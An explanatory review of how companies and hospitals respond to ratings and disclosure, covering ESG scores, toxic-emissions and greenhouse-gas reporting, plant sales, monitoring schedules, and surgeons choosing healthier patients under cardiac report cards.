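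In a post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, Lewis and Carlos suggest that managers reacted this way because they worried about investors and disliked the extra scrutiny that came with the label, rather than because praise made them complacent. At the time, most investors thought a company's job was to maximise returns to shareholders, so they took a public label for generosity as a sign that managers were giving their money away. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise favourably rated companies, but they reacted much more slowly than the companies did, so managers must have acted on what they expected investors to do.

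Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the generous companies had given more than the others for many years before the rating began. The 1.5 per cent threshold is a more plausible explanation. A company that gave 2.5 per cent got the same label as one that gave 1.5 per cent, so some managers may have cut the extra giving that did not affect their label. If so, many companies should have ended up just above the threshold, whereas managers who wanted to lose the label would have gone below it. An average of about 1.5 per cent is consistent with either explanation.

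These findings are compatible with the pollution studies if managers mainly respond to what they expect investors and other powerful outsiders to do. Charity costs shareholders money, while cutting pollution can save materials and prevent fines. Attitudes also changed between the two periods. In *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Investment Recommendations*, Ioannou and Serafeim found that analysts in the early 1990s were more pessimistic about companies with high social ratings, and that this pessimism faded over time. Lewis and Carlos don't expect the same drop in giving today, though they think praise could still backfire on issues that divide the public.

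The pollution studies can't rule out complacency among companies with the best environmental grades. Sharkey and Bromley grouped companies with strengths together with companies that had neither strengths nor concerns, and most rated companies had neither. By 2004, fewer than 5% of rated companies had a good or mixed grade, so the combined group's emissions cuts are weak evidence of how companies behave after praise.

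### Whether the grades measured pollution

A company could respond strongly to a grade that had little to do with its performance. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, checked KLD's grades against companies' environmental records. KLD's "concerns" summarised past performance fairly well, and companies with more of them later had slightly more pollution and regulatory violations. Its "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or violations. Chatterji and colleagues also found that KLD could have made better use of publicly available data.

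Companies' response to bad grades is more encouraging because a concern usually pointed to a real problem. The weak link between concerns and later pollution may understate how informative concerns were, because a bad grade that leads a company to clean up will look like a poor forecast. The same reasoning would apply to strengths only if praised companies became dirtier. Investors who chose companies for their strengths may have been rewarding good intentions or good publicity.

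### When raters disagree

KLD now has many competitors, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters together. In an early version of a study, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared five of these raters and found an average correlation of 0.61 between their ratings, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where the three did the work. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.61 means that about three in ten companies in the top half of one rater's list are in the bottom half of another's.

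The published version of *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and traced their disagreement to three sources. Differences in measurement, where raters use different indicators for the same thing, accounted for 56 per cent. One rater might judge pollution by pounds emitted and another by fines paid. Differences in scope, where one rater covers a subject that another leaves out, accounted for 38 per cent, and differences in the weight given to each subject accounted for 6 per cent. The paper also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company influenced the company's scores in individual categories. A company with a poor reputation might therefore get less credit for cutting its emissions than a company the rater already liked.

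Disagreement among raters can weaken a company's incentive to improve. Suppose cleaner equipment costs a company $3 million, and it saves $1 million in financing costs for each rater that raises its score. The equipment is worth buying if all five raters raise the score, but not if only two do. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) cites an argument by Azarmsa and Shapiro that disagreement may lead companies to put too little effort into improving.

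However, the effect of raters' disagreement depends on its source. If raters measure the same pollution in different ways, cleaner equipment should eventually raise a company's score with all of them, while a trick that fools one rater may fail with the others. This extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's point about the test and the homework to several raters. Raters that cover different subjects don't provide this protection, because work on a subject that only one rater covers earns credit only from that rater. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single standard ESG rating partly because companies could manipulate it and partly because it would lock in an imperfect measure and discourage research into better ones.

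Companies seem to find it worthwhile to manage their score with a single rater, even when there are many. Cornaggia and Cornaggia studied scores from 2009 to 2019 at Sustainalytics, a large rater that adds up dozens of weighted criteria. When Sustainalytics raised a criterion's weight by one percentage point, companies' scores on that criterion rose in the same month by about 14 per cent of a typical change, faster than most companies could change their operations. The effect was largest for criteria about preparedness, many of which ask whether a company has a written policy on a subject such as data privacy or money laundering.

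Sustainalytics sends companies a draft of their rating for comment, so they can supply a new policy or argue for a higher score. The effect was stronger at companies with more ESG-focused investors and at those that earned more of their revenue in Europe, where customers tend to care more about ESG issues. In this case, pressure from investors and customers seems to have produced cosmetic compliance. The part of the score that moved with the weights did not predict fewer damaging news reports over the following year, and there was little evidence that it predicted toxic emissions over the following two years.

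Sustainalytics may also have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed its weight. Scores did become more volatile then, as expected if the scoring had changed. But a new scoring method could just as easily have lowered scores as raised them, and on average they rose.

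## Emissions disclosure: real cuts and displaced pollution

The emissions figures that researchers used to study KLD's environmental grades came from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public US register of industrial chemicals. Companies also respond to the register itself, although it contains no grades. They must report how many pounds of each listed chemical each plant released, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures every year. Newspapers and campaigners can add up these figures and publish rankings of the worst polluters. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, reports that many corporate environmental managers told him they closely watched their competitors' figures to see how their own company ranked.

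### What plants have to report

The first Toxics Release Inventory reports covered 1987. More than 20,000 plants now report each year, and the list covers over 800 chemicals and chemical categories, according to the EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025). A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and in one year makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. These reporting thresholds are much lower for some especially persistent chemicals.

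The rules don't require a plant to reduce its pollution or even measure it. A plant that already has suitable measurements must use them. Otherwise it makes a "reasonable estimate", for example by comparing the weight of a chemical that came in with the weight that left in its products. A senior manager certifies the result.

Since 2013 plants have had to file electronically, using software that prompts them to correct likely errors. EPA staff then contact some of the plants, according to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*. The staff look for the largest rises and falls, identical figures two years in a row, and plants that hold a lot of a chemical that evaporates easily but report almost no air pollution. These checks can catch mistakes and obvious lies, but a plant that always chose the most flattering of several reasonable estimates would probably pass.

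A plant's reported total can also fall much faster than its pollution. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent in one year and 9,900 pounds in the next, and all of it evaporates. Its pollution has dropped by about 6 per cent, but its reported total drops from 10,500 pounds to nothing because the plant is now below the reporting limit. The EPA contacts plants that stop reporting, but this plant would have a valid reason for stopping.

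Adding up pounds creates another problem, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. Suppose a company releases 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent and 100 pounds of a metal that does 1,000 times as much harm per pound. If it halves its solvent releases but not its metal releases, its total falls by about half but the harm falls by less than 5 per cent. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of plants responded when the EPA added chemicals to the list. Large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones. Private firms and plants close to their company's headquarters cut harmful emissions more aggressively.

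### The stock market's reaction

The EPA first released the figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that print journalists were more likely to write about a company the more pollution it had reported. He also found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of the release, relative to how their shares would normally have moved given the rest of the market. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industry.

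Comparing companies within an industry rules out explanations that apply to the whole industry, such as a cheaper filter. But it doesn't show that falling share prices caused the cuts. A company that had an unusually dirty first year, or overestimated its releases, would have disappointed investors and would probably have reported lower releases later even if it did nothing. Overestimates are a real possibility, since Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, notes that the 1987 data are widely considered unreliable. Investors may also have sold shares in companies that they expected regulators to pursue. In that case, the regulators rather than the investors may have made those companies clean up.

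Bui also found a flaw in how these studies tested whether the share price falls were due to chance. All the companies' figures came out on the same day, so other news that day could have moved many of their shares at once. If bad economic news lowered the value of 300 industrial companies, treating them as 300 independent pieces of evidence would make the result look far more certain than it was. When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant abnormal returns at petroleum companies. She did not apply the correction to other industries.

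Reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994. Nobody had tracked toxic emissions before 1987, so no one can check whether they were already falling, but many people took the drop as proof that the inventory worked. Bui studied oil refineries, which reported some of the steepest declines. She found that they had become substantially cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. But she also found strong evidence that the improvement was partly a by-product of regulation of other air pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Refineries also polluted less, relative to their size, in states with their own goals for reducing toxic pollution. She concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments figures to base stricter rules on, and that people had overstated its effect.

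### Greenhouse gas disclosure

Later laws on greenhouse gases provide better evidence, because they applied to only some companies and because researchers have emissions data from before the laws took full effect. Researchers can therefore subtract the general trend, as they do when they compare rated companies with unrated ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that emissions in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the laws.

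In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) studied the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which in 2010 covered more than 6,200 industrial facilities responsible for roughly half of US emissions. The facilities began measuring their emissions that year, but the EPA did not publish the figures until January 2012. Tomar compared them with Canadian facilities, which had been disclosing their emissions since 2004 and so faced no new disclosure. After publication, emissions at US facilities fell by 7.9 per cent relative to the Canadian ones. A cut of that size at every facility in the programme would have saved about 250 million tons a year.

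Tomar's estimate allows for different trends in different industries, and his further tests suggest that companies did not simply produce less or move production abroad. They also increased their capital spending, which is consistent with buying cleaner equipment. The comparison with Canada can't rule out something else that affected only US facilities around 2012, such as a policy change, but another of his tests makes this less likely. Facilities that were more carbon-intensive than their peers later made larger cuts, but only when Tomar compared them using figures that were public at the time. The pattern did not appear when he used more recent figures that the EPA had not yet published. This suggests that it was not just regression to the mean, which should have been at least as strong in the unpublished figures.

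Managers seem to have compared their facilities with rivals' and acted on what they saw. The published data often cover individual boilers and furnaces, which helps managers see where a rival is doing better. After disclosure, the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20 to 31 per cent. Facilities came to share more processes with their cleaner peers and fewer with their dirtier ones. Companies that often looked up their peers' financial information also made larger emissions cuts.

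Measuring emissions without publishing them appears to have done little to reduce them. Tomar found no significant reduction when facilities first reported to the EPA privately, though this result is less certain because he had to estimate their emissions for 2008 and 2009. He also found larger cuts in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, and no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Together with Bui's conclusion about refineries and the stronger response to KLD's bad grades in regulated industries, this suggests that companies often take publicity seriously because regulation might follow.

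Since 2013 Britain has required listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The public register of the EU Emissions Trading System, which caps emissions and requires plants to hold a permit for each ton, already listed figures for individual European plants. But anyone who wanted a company's total had to work out which plants it owned. The law did roughly what a rating does, by gathering scattered public information into one visible number.

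Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, traced the plants in the register to their owners over ten years. They compared European plants owned by British listed companies with those owned by listed companies from other EU countries. The British group's emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others. Emissions also fell by about 10 per cent relative to sales, so the companies weren't simply shrinking. Their gross margins did not change significantly. Both groups had to buy permits in the same market, so a higher permit price can't easily explain the difference.

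A British company that emits less can sell its spare emissions permits to a company that then emits more. If some of the buyers were in the comparison group, the gap between the groups would widen by more than European emissions fell. Downar and colleagues mention outsourcing carbon-intensive work as one way to reduce emissions. They could not rule out that companies had moved emissions to plants outside Europe, though they cite another study that found no evidence of this.

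The size of the British effect is uncertain too. In an earlier version of the same study, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) put it at 14 to 18 per cent. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16 per cent, using figures that companies had volunteered and estimates by private data providers. The 8 per cent figure is more trustworthy because it comes from verified reports for individual plants. The American reports had no outside verification, and when Tomar wrote, the EPA had never penalised anyone under the programme. Tomar's estimate for the US is similar to the 8 per cent figure, which is mild evidence against the idea that US facilities merely reported less than they emitted.

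### Selling the polluting plant

A company can lower its reported emissions without lying by selling the plant that produces them. Suppose a company releases 100 tons of a chemical a year, 90 of them from one plant. It sells that plant to a supplier and keeps buying what the plant makes. The company now reports 10 tons, a 90 per cent cut, but people living near the plant breathe the same air as before. This is boundary shifting, which Cohen foresaw in 2001 when he warned that a company could get off the top of the TRI list by turning a subsidiary into a supplier.

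*Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) used EPA data to track polluting US plants as they were sold (Gies College of Business, 2025). Companies tended to sell these plants after environmental incidents. The buyers faced weaker environmental pressure and tended to be private companies that no ESG agency rated. They often already had a supply relationship or joint venture with the seller.

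Pollution did not decline after the sales, either in total or relative to plant activity. But the sellers' ESG ratings rose, their compliance costs fell, and they promoted their sustainable policies in later conference calls with investors.

Selling a plant could improve a company's finances for reasons unrelated to pollution, so Duchin and colleagues looked at sales of plants that didn't pollute. Most of the effects were absent for those sales. They conclude that rating agencies, regulators and socially minded investors fail to recognise that selling a polluting plant doesn't reduce pollution.

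The sales may have done more harm than is apparent from the flat pollution figures, because the buyers were under less pressure than the sellers to clean up the plants. If a seller would have fitted cleaner equipment had it kept the plant, the sale prevented a real cut in pollution; otherwise, the sale left pollution unchanged and only misled people who relied on the rating.

A company's total emissions can fall because it sells a plant, so studies that measure these totals call for caution. Tomar's result is less affected by this problem because he followed individual facilities, and a facility keeps its emissions record when it changes owners.

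### Moving emissions to suppliers

Outsourcing has the same effect on a company's figures without any plant changing hands. In greenhouse gas accounting, Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 covers those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, both from its suppliers and from its products after they are sold. The British law requires companies to report only Scopes 1 and 2. Yet Scope 3 emissions are on average 11.4 times Scopes 1 and 2 combined, according to a 2021 report by the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary reporting scheme, cited in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*.

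At that ratio, a company with 10 tons of emissions in Scopes 1 and 2 would have 114 tons in Scope 3. If it moved work that emits 5 tons to a supplier, the figure it had to publish would halve, but the total would stay at 124 tons, or rise if the supplier used dirtier equipment.

A supplier in a country with its own disclosure law might have to report those 5 tons, but elsewhere they could go undisclosed. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) presents a theoretical model of the costs and benefits of measurement when disclosure rules differ between jurisdictions. In the model, companies generate Scope 1 emissions by producing goods themselves and Scope 3 emissions by outsourcing. Requiring companies to report Scope 3 would reveal some of the missing emissions, but a company usually can't measure its suppliers' emissions directly, so the rater would have more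 complete but less accurate data.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Companies can also change when they pollute. The best evidence comes from how American regulators monitor city air, which doesn't involve ratings but shows what can happen when people know the measurement schedule in advance.

Under the Clean Air Act, many monitoring sites take readings only once every six days, on a public schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on the other five days. The gap came from short-lived reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially during periods when pollution was high and a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Quieter weekend traffic can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle puts monitored days on every day of the week in turn.

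Suppose a monitor runs one day in every six, and pollution is 10 units on that day and 11 on each of the other five. The official average is 10, but the true average is about 10.8. A city with a limit of 10.5 would pass when it should have failed.

Local governments seem partly responsible. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that officials helped coordinate the reductions. Industry may have been involved too. The American Economic Association notes in a summary of the study that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing and mining.

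Monitoring every day would remove the predictable gaps, but only if the monitors stay on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether monitors stopped recording on days when local governments issued pollution alerts based on their own forecasts. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the researchers found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

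The EPA's Acid Rain Program, which covers power plants, discourages gaps in emissions data. If a plant loses too much data, the program replaces the missing readings with the plant's highest recent values, according to an interview with Resources for the Future, a research organisation. A missing reading then usually makes the plant look worse than a real one would, and plants in the program report nearly all of their data.

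Annual TRI totals are harder to manipulate through timing, because they are supposed to cover the whole year. But a plant's operators could base their estimate on tests from a few unusually clean days. The rules forbid them to use measurements they know are unrepresentative, though an outsider would struggle to prove what they knew.

Companies might also cut pollution temporarily when investors visit. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) uses daily satellite data to compare air pollution around Chinese manufacturers' plants on visit days and ordinary days. The comparison is possible because these companies must disclose when investors visit their sites. If a plant is cleaner than usual during a visit, satellite data would give investors a more accurate picture of its pollution than the tour.

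### Comparing reports with measurements

Misreporting is the simplest way to lower a reported figure. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the TRI with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitors. When companies reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always record similar drops in concentration.

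A plant's reported emissions can differ from nearby monitor readings even if the plant didn't lie. A monitor picks up a chemical from every source nearby, including traffic and businesses too small to report, and the wind may carry the plant's emissions away from it. The plant may also have changed how it estimates its releases. If it replaces a cautious assumption with a realistic one, its reported emissions fall and the air stays the same, but the new figure may be more accurate. That correction would still mislead anyone using reported emissions to judge whether disclosure reduced pollution, just as a false report would.

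De Marchi and Hamilton also applied a test accountants use to look for fraud. In many sets of naturally occurring numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30 per cent of the time and 9 less than 5 per cent of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. If the first digits of a chemical's measured concentrations show a similar pattern, those in accurate reports of its emissions should too. People who make numbers up tend to spread the first digits too evenly. The test can raise suspicion about a whole set of reports, but it can't identify which plants are responsible or whether they reported too much or too little. Innocent rounding can also distort the pattern.

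Since that study, the EPA has introduced electronic filing, which should at least have reduced careless errors. But *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites recent research that found pervasive misstatement of carbon emissions by listed US companies. It also cites other research that found investors barely reacted when companies missed their carbon targets. If both findings hold, companies risk little by exaggerating their progress.

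### Which measurement would show a real cut

In the hypothetical cases below, a company starts with 100 tons of emissions and reports 60 a year later. Production stays the same throughout.

| What the company did | Company's reported total | Reported total for its original plants, whoever owns them | The same, plus suppliers that took over work | Independent measurement of all these sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
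| Fitted cleaner equipment | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sold a plant that emits 40 tons | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outsourced work that emits 40 tons | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Under-reported by 40 tons, or tested only on clean days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

A company's reported total is the same whether it cut emissions, sold plants, outsourced production, or reported falsely or selectively, so the total alone can't show whether pollution fell or moved elsewhere. Tracking the original plants reveals a sale, and counting suppliers' emissions reveals outsourcing. Only independent measurement, done continuously or on days the company can't predict, reveals misreporting.

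Tracking emissions at every plant a company sells is expensive, and few raters could do it. A cheaper step is to recalculate last year's figure as though the company had already sold the plant. Suppose a company emits 100 tons, sells a plant that accounts for 90 of them, and reports 12 tons the next year. Its total has fallen by 88 per cent, but emissions from the plants it kept have risen from 10 tons to 12, and on that basis its score should go down. The recalculation removes the credit for the sale, but someone still has to measure emissions at the sold plant under its new owner to find out whether pollution fell.

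## Hospital report cards and the choice of patients

A surgeon can lower her reported death rate by not operating on people who are likely to die, much as a company can lower its reported emissions by selling a dirty plant. Much of the evidence about surgeons comes from coronary artery bypass surgery, which uses a piece of artery or vein from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage near the heart. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for this operation in the early 1990s, in what became known as report cards.

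### How the report cards worked

According to Zhang (2011), *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, the *New York Times* printed the adjusted death rate of every hospital in New York State that performed bypass surgery on 5 December 1990. The state's health department had not planned to name surgeons, but *Newsday*, a Long Island newspaper, sued for their figures, won, and published them in December 1991. From 1992 the department published the hospitals' and surgeons' figures every year, leaving out surgeons with fewer than 200 bypass operations in three years. If a hospital's or surgeon's rate is far above the state average, a state committee reviews the case and may ask for a temporary halt to operations.

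Pennsylvania followed in November 1992, also naming both hospitals and surgeons. The state calculates a normal range for each surgeon's deaths, given how ill the patients were, and reports whether the actual figure is below, within or above it (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2010, *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*).

A raw death rate would make surgeons who take the sickest patients look bad, so both states adjust for risk. Statisticians use the records of past patients to estimate how likely each new patient was to die, given age, other illnesses and similar facts. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of deaths to expect if the surgeon were exactly average. A common way to turn this into a score is

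adjusted death rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

If the state average death rate is 3 per cent, a surgeon who loses six patients when the formula predicted eight deaths scores 2.25 per cent, while one who loses only three when it predicted two scores 4.5 per cent.

### Turning away one patient

The formula can adjust only for what is in the records. Suppose a surgeon of average skill has 100 patients, one of whom has severe, badly controlled diabetes. The records show only that this patient has diabetes, so the formula puts his risk of dying at 10 per cent. The surgeon has examined him and knows the risk is closer to 50 per cent. The formula's estimates for the other 99 patients are accurate and add up to 2.9 expected deaths.

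| What the surgeon does | True average number of deaths | Deaths the formula expects | Adjusted death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on all 100 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.4% |
| Turns the diabetic patient away | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0% |

If the surgeon turns the patient away, her rating goes from worse than average to average without any change in her skill. If he has a 70 per cent chance of dying without the operation, her refusal makes his death more likely. But his death would not appear on her report card, which covers only patients who had the operation.

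A better formula would not fully solve this problem. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two reasons why surgeons might avoid very ill patients even if the formula included everything the surgeons know. One is fear of bad luck. If the formula correctly put the diabetic patient's risk at 50 per cent, operating on him would not hurt the surgeon's score on average. But if her other 99 patients did as well as expected, she would score about 2.6 per cent if he lived and 3.4 per cent if he died. A surgeon who dreads being near the bottom of a public list may prefer to turn him away and be sure of scoring 3 per cent.

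The other reason applies to poor surgeons, who probably do almost as well as good surgeons with fairly healthy patients but much worse with very sick ones. A poor surgeon who treats only healthy patients is therefore hard to tell from a good one.

### Recording more illnesses

A hospital can also improve its score by raising the number of deaths the formula predicts. Suppose it has 500 bypass patients and 15 deaths, exactly as many as predicted, so it scores 3 per cent. Its staff then record lung disease for 50 patients whose files would previously have omitted it, and each entry adds five percentage points to that patient's estimated risk. The predicted number of deaths rises to 17.5, so the hospital's score improves to about 2.6 per cent with the same 15 deaths.

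This is misreporting if the 50 patients don't have lung disease, but if they do, the new score is more accurate and the old one was unfair to the hospital. Patients get no better care either way, so a fall in adjusted death rates after a state introduces report cards may partly reflect more thorough paperwork. If all hospitals add such entries and the state then re-estimates its formula, most of the advantage disappears, except for hospitals that add more than the rest.

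### What happened to heart patients

To find out whether surgeons were choosing patients, Dranove and colleagues needed a measure of illness that hospitals could not easily change in response to the report cards, so they used the cost of each patient's hospital care in the year before treatment. Their data came from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, and covered nearly all elderly patients who had a heart attack or bypass surgery between 1987 and 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, the same difference-in-differences method that researchers used for greenhouse gas disclosure.

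The patients who had bypass surgery in the two states became healthier as a group. Between 1990 and 1994, their average hospital costs in the year before treatment fell from $4,850 to $4,511, adjusted for inflation, while the average in all other states stayed at about $3,660. In the study's fuller comparison, which accounts for differences between hospitals, the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states. Heart attack patients in the two states did not show a similar change, so the change was in whom surgeons operated on.

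In a 1995 survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 per cent of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because a death rate for bypass patients alone leaves out people whom surgeons turned away. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients usually go into the hospital where they first arrive, so hospitals have little chance to choose among them. The researchers counted patients as sicker if they had been in hospital during the year before the heart attack, as about 29 per cent had.

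| Change in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states | Healthier heart attack patients | Sicker heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery within a year | More | Little change |
| Angioplasty (opening the artery without bypass surgery) within a year | No clear change | Fewer, by about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points |
| Return to hospital with heart failure within a year | Slightly fewer | More, by about 2 percentage points |
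| Return to hospital with another heart attack within a year | Little change | More, by just under half a point |
| Death within a year | No clear change | More in one version of the analysis, no clear change in the other |

For comparison, about 9.4 per cent of all elderly heart attack patients returned to hospital with heart failure in 1994. Hospital spending also rose for both healthier and sicker patients, though this result was not statistically significant when the study used only three nearby states as the comparison group. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

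The study also found a benefit in where patients were treated. Very sick patients probably gain most from a good hospital, so it helps if report cards steer them there. After the report cards came out, teaching hospitals, which the study treated as better on average, took in sicker heart attack patients than before. The heart attack patients within each hospital also became more alike, which suggests that hospitals were specialising.

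Wang and colleagues object that this evidence is indirect because it does not use the ratings themselves. They studied Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005 and found that patients avoided poorly rated surgeons about equally, however ill they were, so the ratings did not seem to lead the sickest patients to the best surgeons.

Missed treatments cannot explain all of the harm to sicker patients. At most 1.7 in 100 missed an angioplasty, and the number of bypass operations hardly changed. Even if every patient who missed an angioplasty had returned with heart failure, that would not account for two extra returns per 100. Dranove and colleagues suspect that delays and other changes in care, which they could not observe, caused some of the harm. Treatment did become slower, with fewer heart attack patients having surgery or angioplasty within a day.

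Another explanation is that something unrelated to the report cards harmed sick heart patients in those two states. The study checked for this by comparing the two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, and by allowing the two states their own trend. The harm to sicker patients remained in both tests. But only two states published report cards, so one unnoticed local change could have affected the result substantially.

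The data end at most four years after the first report card. Dranove and colleagues expect that over a longer period some weak surgeons would give up bypass surgery and others would work to improve their skills. They accept that these gains could outweigh the early harm. They also suggest that states rate hospitals on the outcomes of all patients with an illness, not only those who have an operation. A hospital then could not improve its score by refusing to operate on a patient it had already admitted, because the patient's death would still count.

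### Falling deaths in New York

Earlier studies had been much more favourable. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that far fewer New Yorkers died after bypass surgery once the report cards began. Peterson's group estimated that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to the rest of the country.

Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall among bypass patients alone, whose one-year death rate dropped by about one percentage point relative to other states. They attribute it to surgeons choosing healthier patients, since heart attack patients as a whole did not benefit. But past hospital costs are too rough a measure of how sick patients were to show how much of the fall came from easier cases, so better surgery may explain some of it.

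Some hospitals did improve. Zhang retells a case from Chassin (2002) in which a New York hospital reviewed its programme after the report cards. It found that its best surgeon was so busy with planned operations that urgent and difficult cases went to two colleagues with little training in adult heart surgery. The hospital hired another surgeon to take over some of the planned operations, gave the difficult cases to its best surgeon, and asked the other two to stop doing bypasses.

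A hospital that wants a low death rate should give its riskiest patients to its best surgeon, but once each surgeon has a score, that surgeon may refuse them to protect her own record. Zhang tested this with emergency heart attack patients in New York. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, hospitals matched risky patients with better surgeons more often after the state published hospital scores, and less often after surgeons' scores came out. Zhang found no such pattern elsewhere or in the state as a whole, and suggests that stronger competition in the city explains the difference.

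A state's average can also improve without any surgeon getting better, if patients leave the worst ones. Wang and colleagues found that Pennsylvania surgeons with poor ratings, or too few operations for a rating, lost patients. Highly rated surgeons did not gain a measurable number, and hospitals' ratings did not affect their patient numbers. In New York, Cutler and colleagues found that hospitals labelled high-mortality did about 10 per cent fewer bypasses a month. Most of the patients they lost were relatively healthy, perhaps because healthier people find it easier to shop around, so the sickest patients may have been the least likely to avoid these hospitals.

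### Lost business and professional pride

A surgeon with a bad score can lose patients, but the score can also bother her simply because she wants to be good at her job. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's report cards to separate these two motives. Surgeons learned from the report cards how their results compared with their peers', which some had misjudged.

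Kolstad found that surgeons responded about four times as strongly to unexpected news about their own performance as to profit incentives. To see how the two responses can be separated, suppose that two surgeons get the same poor score and each expects to lose ten patients because of it. One already knew she was below average, while the other thought she was among the best. If the second surgeon improves more, her wish to do well is a better explanation than lost business.

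His finding helps explain why report cards might matter even where few patients read them. It doesn't show whether the response is good for patients, because a surgeon who is ashamed of her score, like one who fears for her income, can either operate more carefully or choose easier cases. It also suggests that telling surgeons their scores privately might bring much of the benefit, and this would put less pressure on them to turn patients away.

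### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

A study in Wisconsin compared the two approaches. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison that buys health care together, published a report called *QualityCounts* on 24 hospitals in the south of the state. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications in several areas, including heart care and childbirth. The Alliance put the report in the local newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

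Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. The hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random, so although they were similar to the others in size and earlier scores, they may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

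Nine months later the researchers asked hospitals which of seven measures they were taking to make childbirth safer. On average, hospitals in the public report were taking 3.4, those with a private report 2.5, and those with no report 2.0. The results for heart care were similar. Hospitals with poor public scores expected the report to hurt their image but not their market share. They were also the most doubtful that the data were valid, much like the business schools that attacked *BusinessWeek*'s ranking.

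Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, looked at results after two years, because taking more measures doesn't guarantee safer births. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that had started with worse-than-expected childbirth scores, only one still had such a score. Among the hospitals that had started equally badly, about two-thirds of those with private reports still had poor scores, as did almost as many of those with no report. Regression to the mean should have helped all three groups, so it can't easily explain the difference. The heart care results followed the same pattern but were too few to rule out chance.

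Hibbard and colleagues also ran an analysis that gave more weight to larger hospitals and more precise scores. Hospitals with public reports and those with private reports improved by about the same amount in this analysis, and both improved more than hospitals with no report. Those with public reports improved more than those with private reports only when the researchers left out a large regional hospital whose score had worsened.

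There are good reasons to include the regional hospital. Smaller hospitals worried about their scores could have sent difficult births there, improving their own results and worsening the regional hospital's. Excluding it would hide this selection of patients. Hospitals may also have recorded risks more fully, and many of those surveyed were concerned about how consistently hospitals coded their cases.

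The comparison between private reports and no reports is the most reliable, because hospitals were randomly assigned to one or the other. Private reports showed a benefit in the weighted analysis, which fits Kolstad's finding, but hardly any in the simpler count of poorly rated hospitals. It remains uncertain whether publishing the reports adds much to private feedback.

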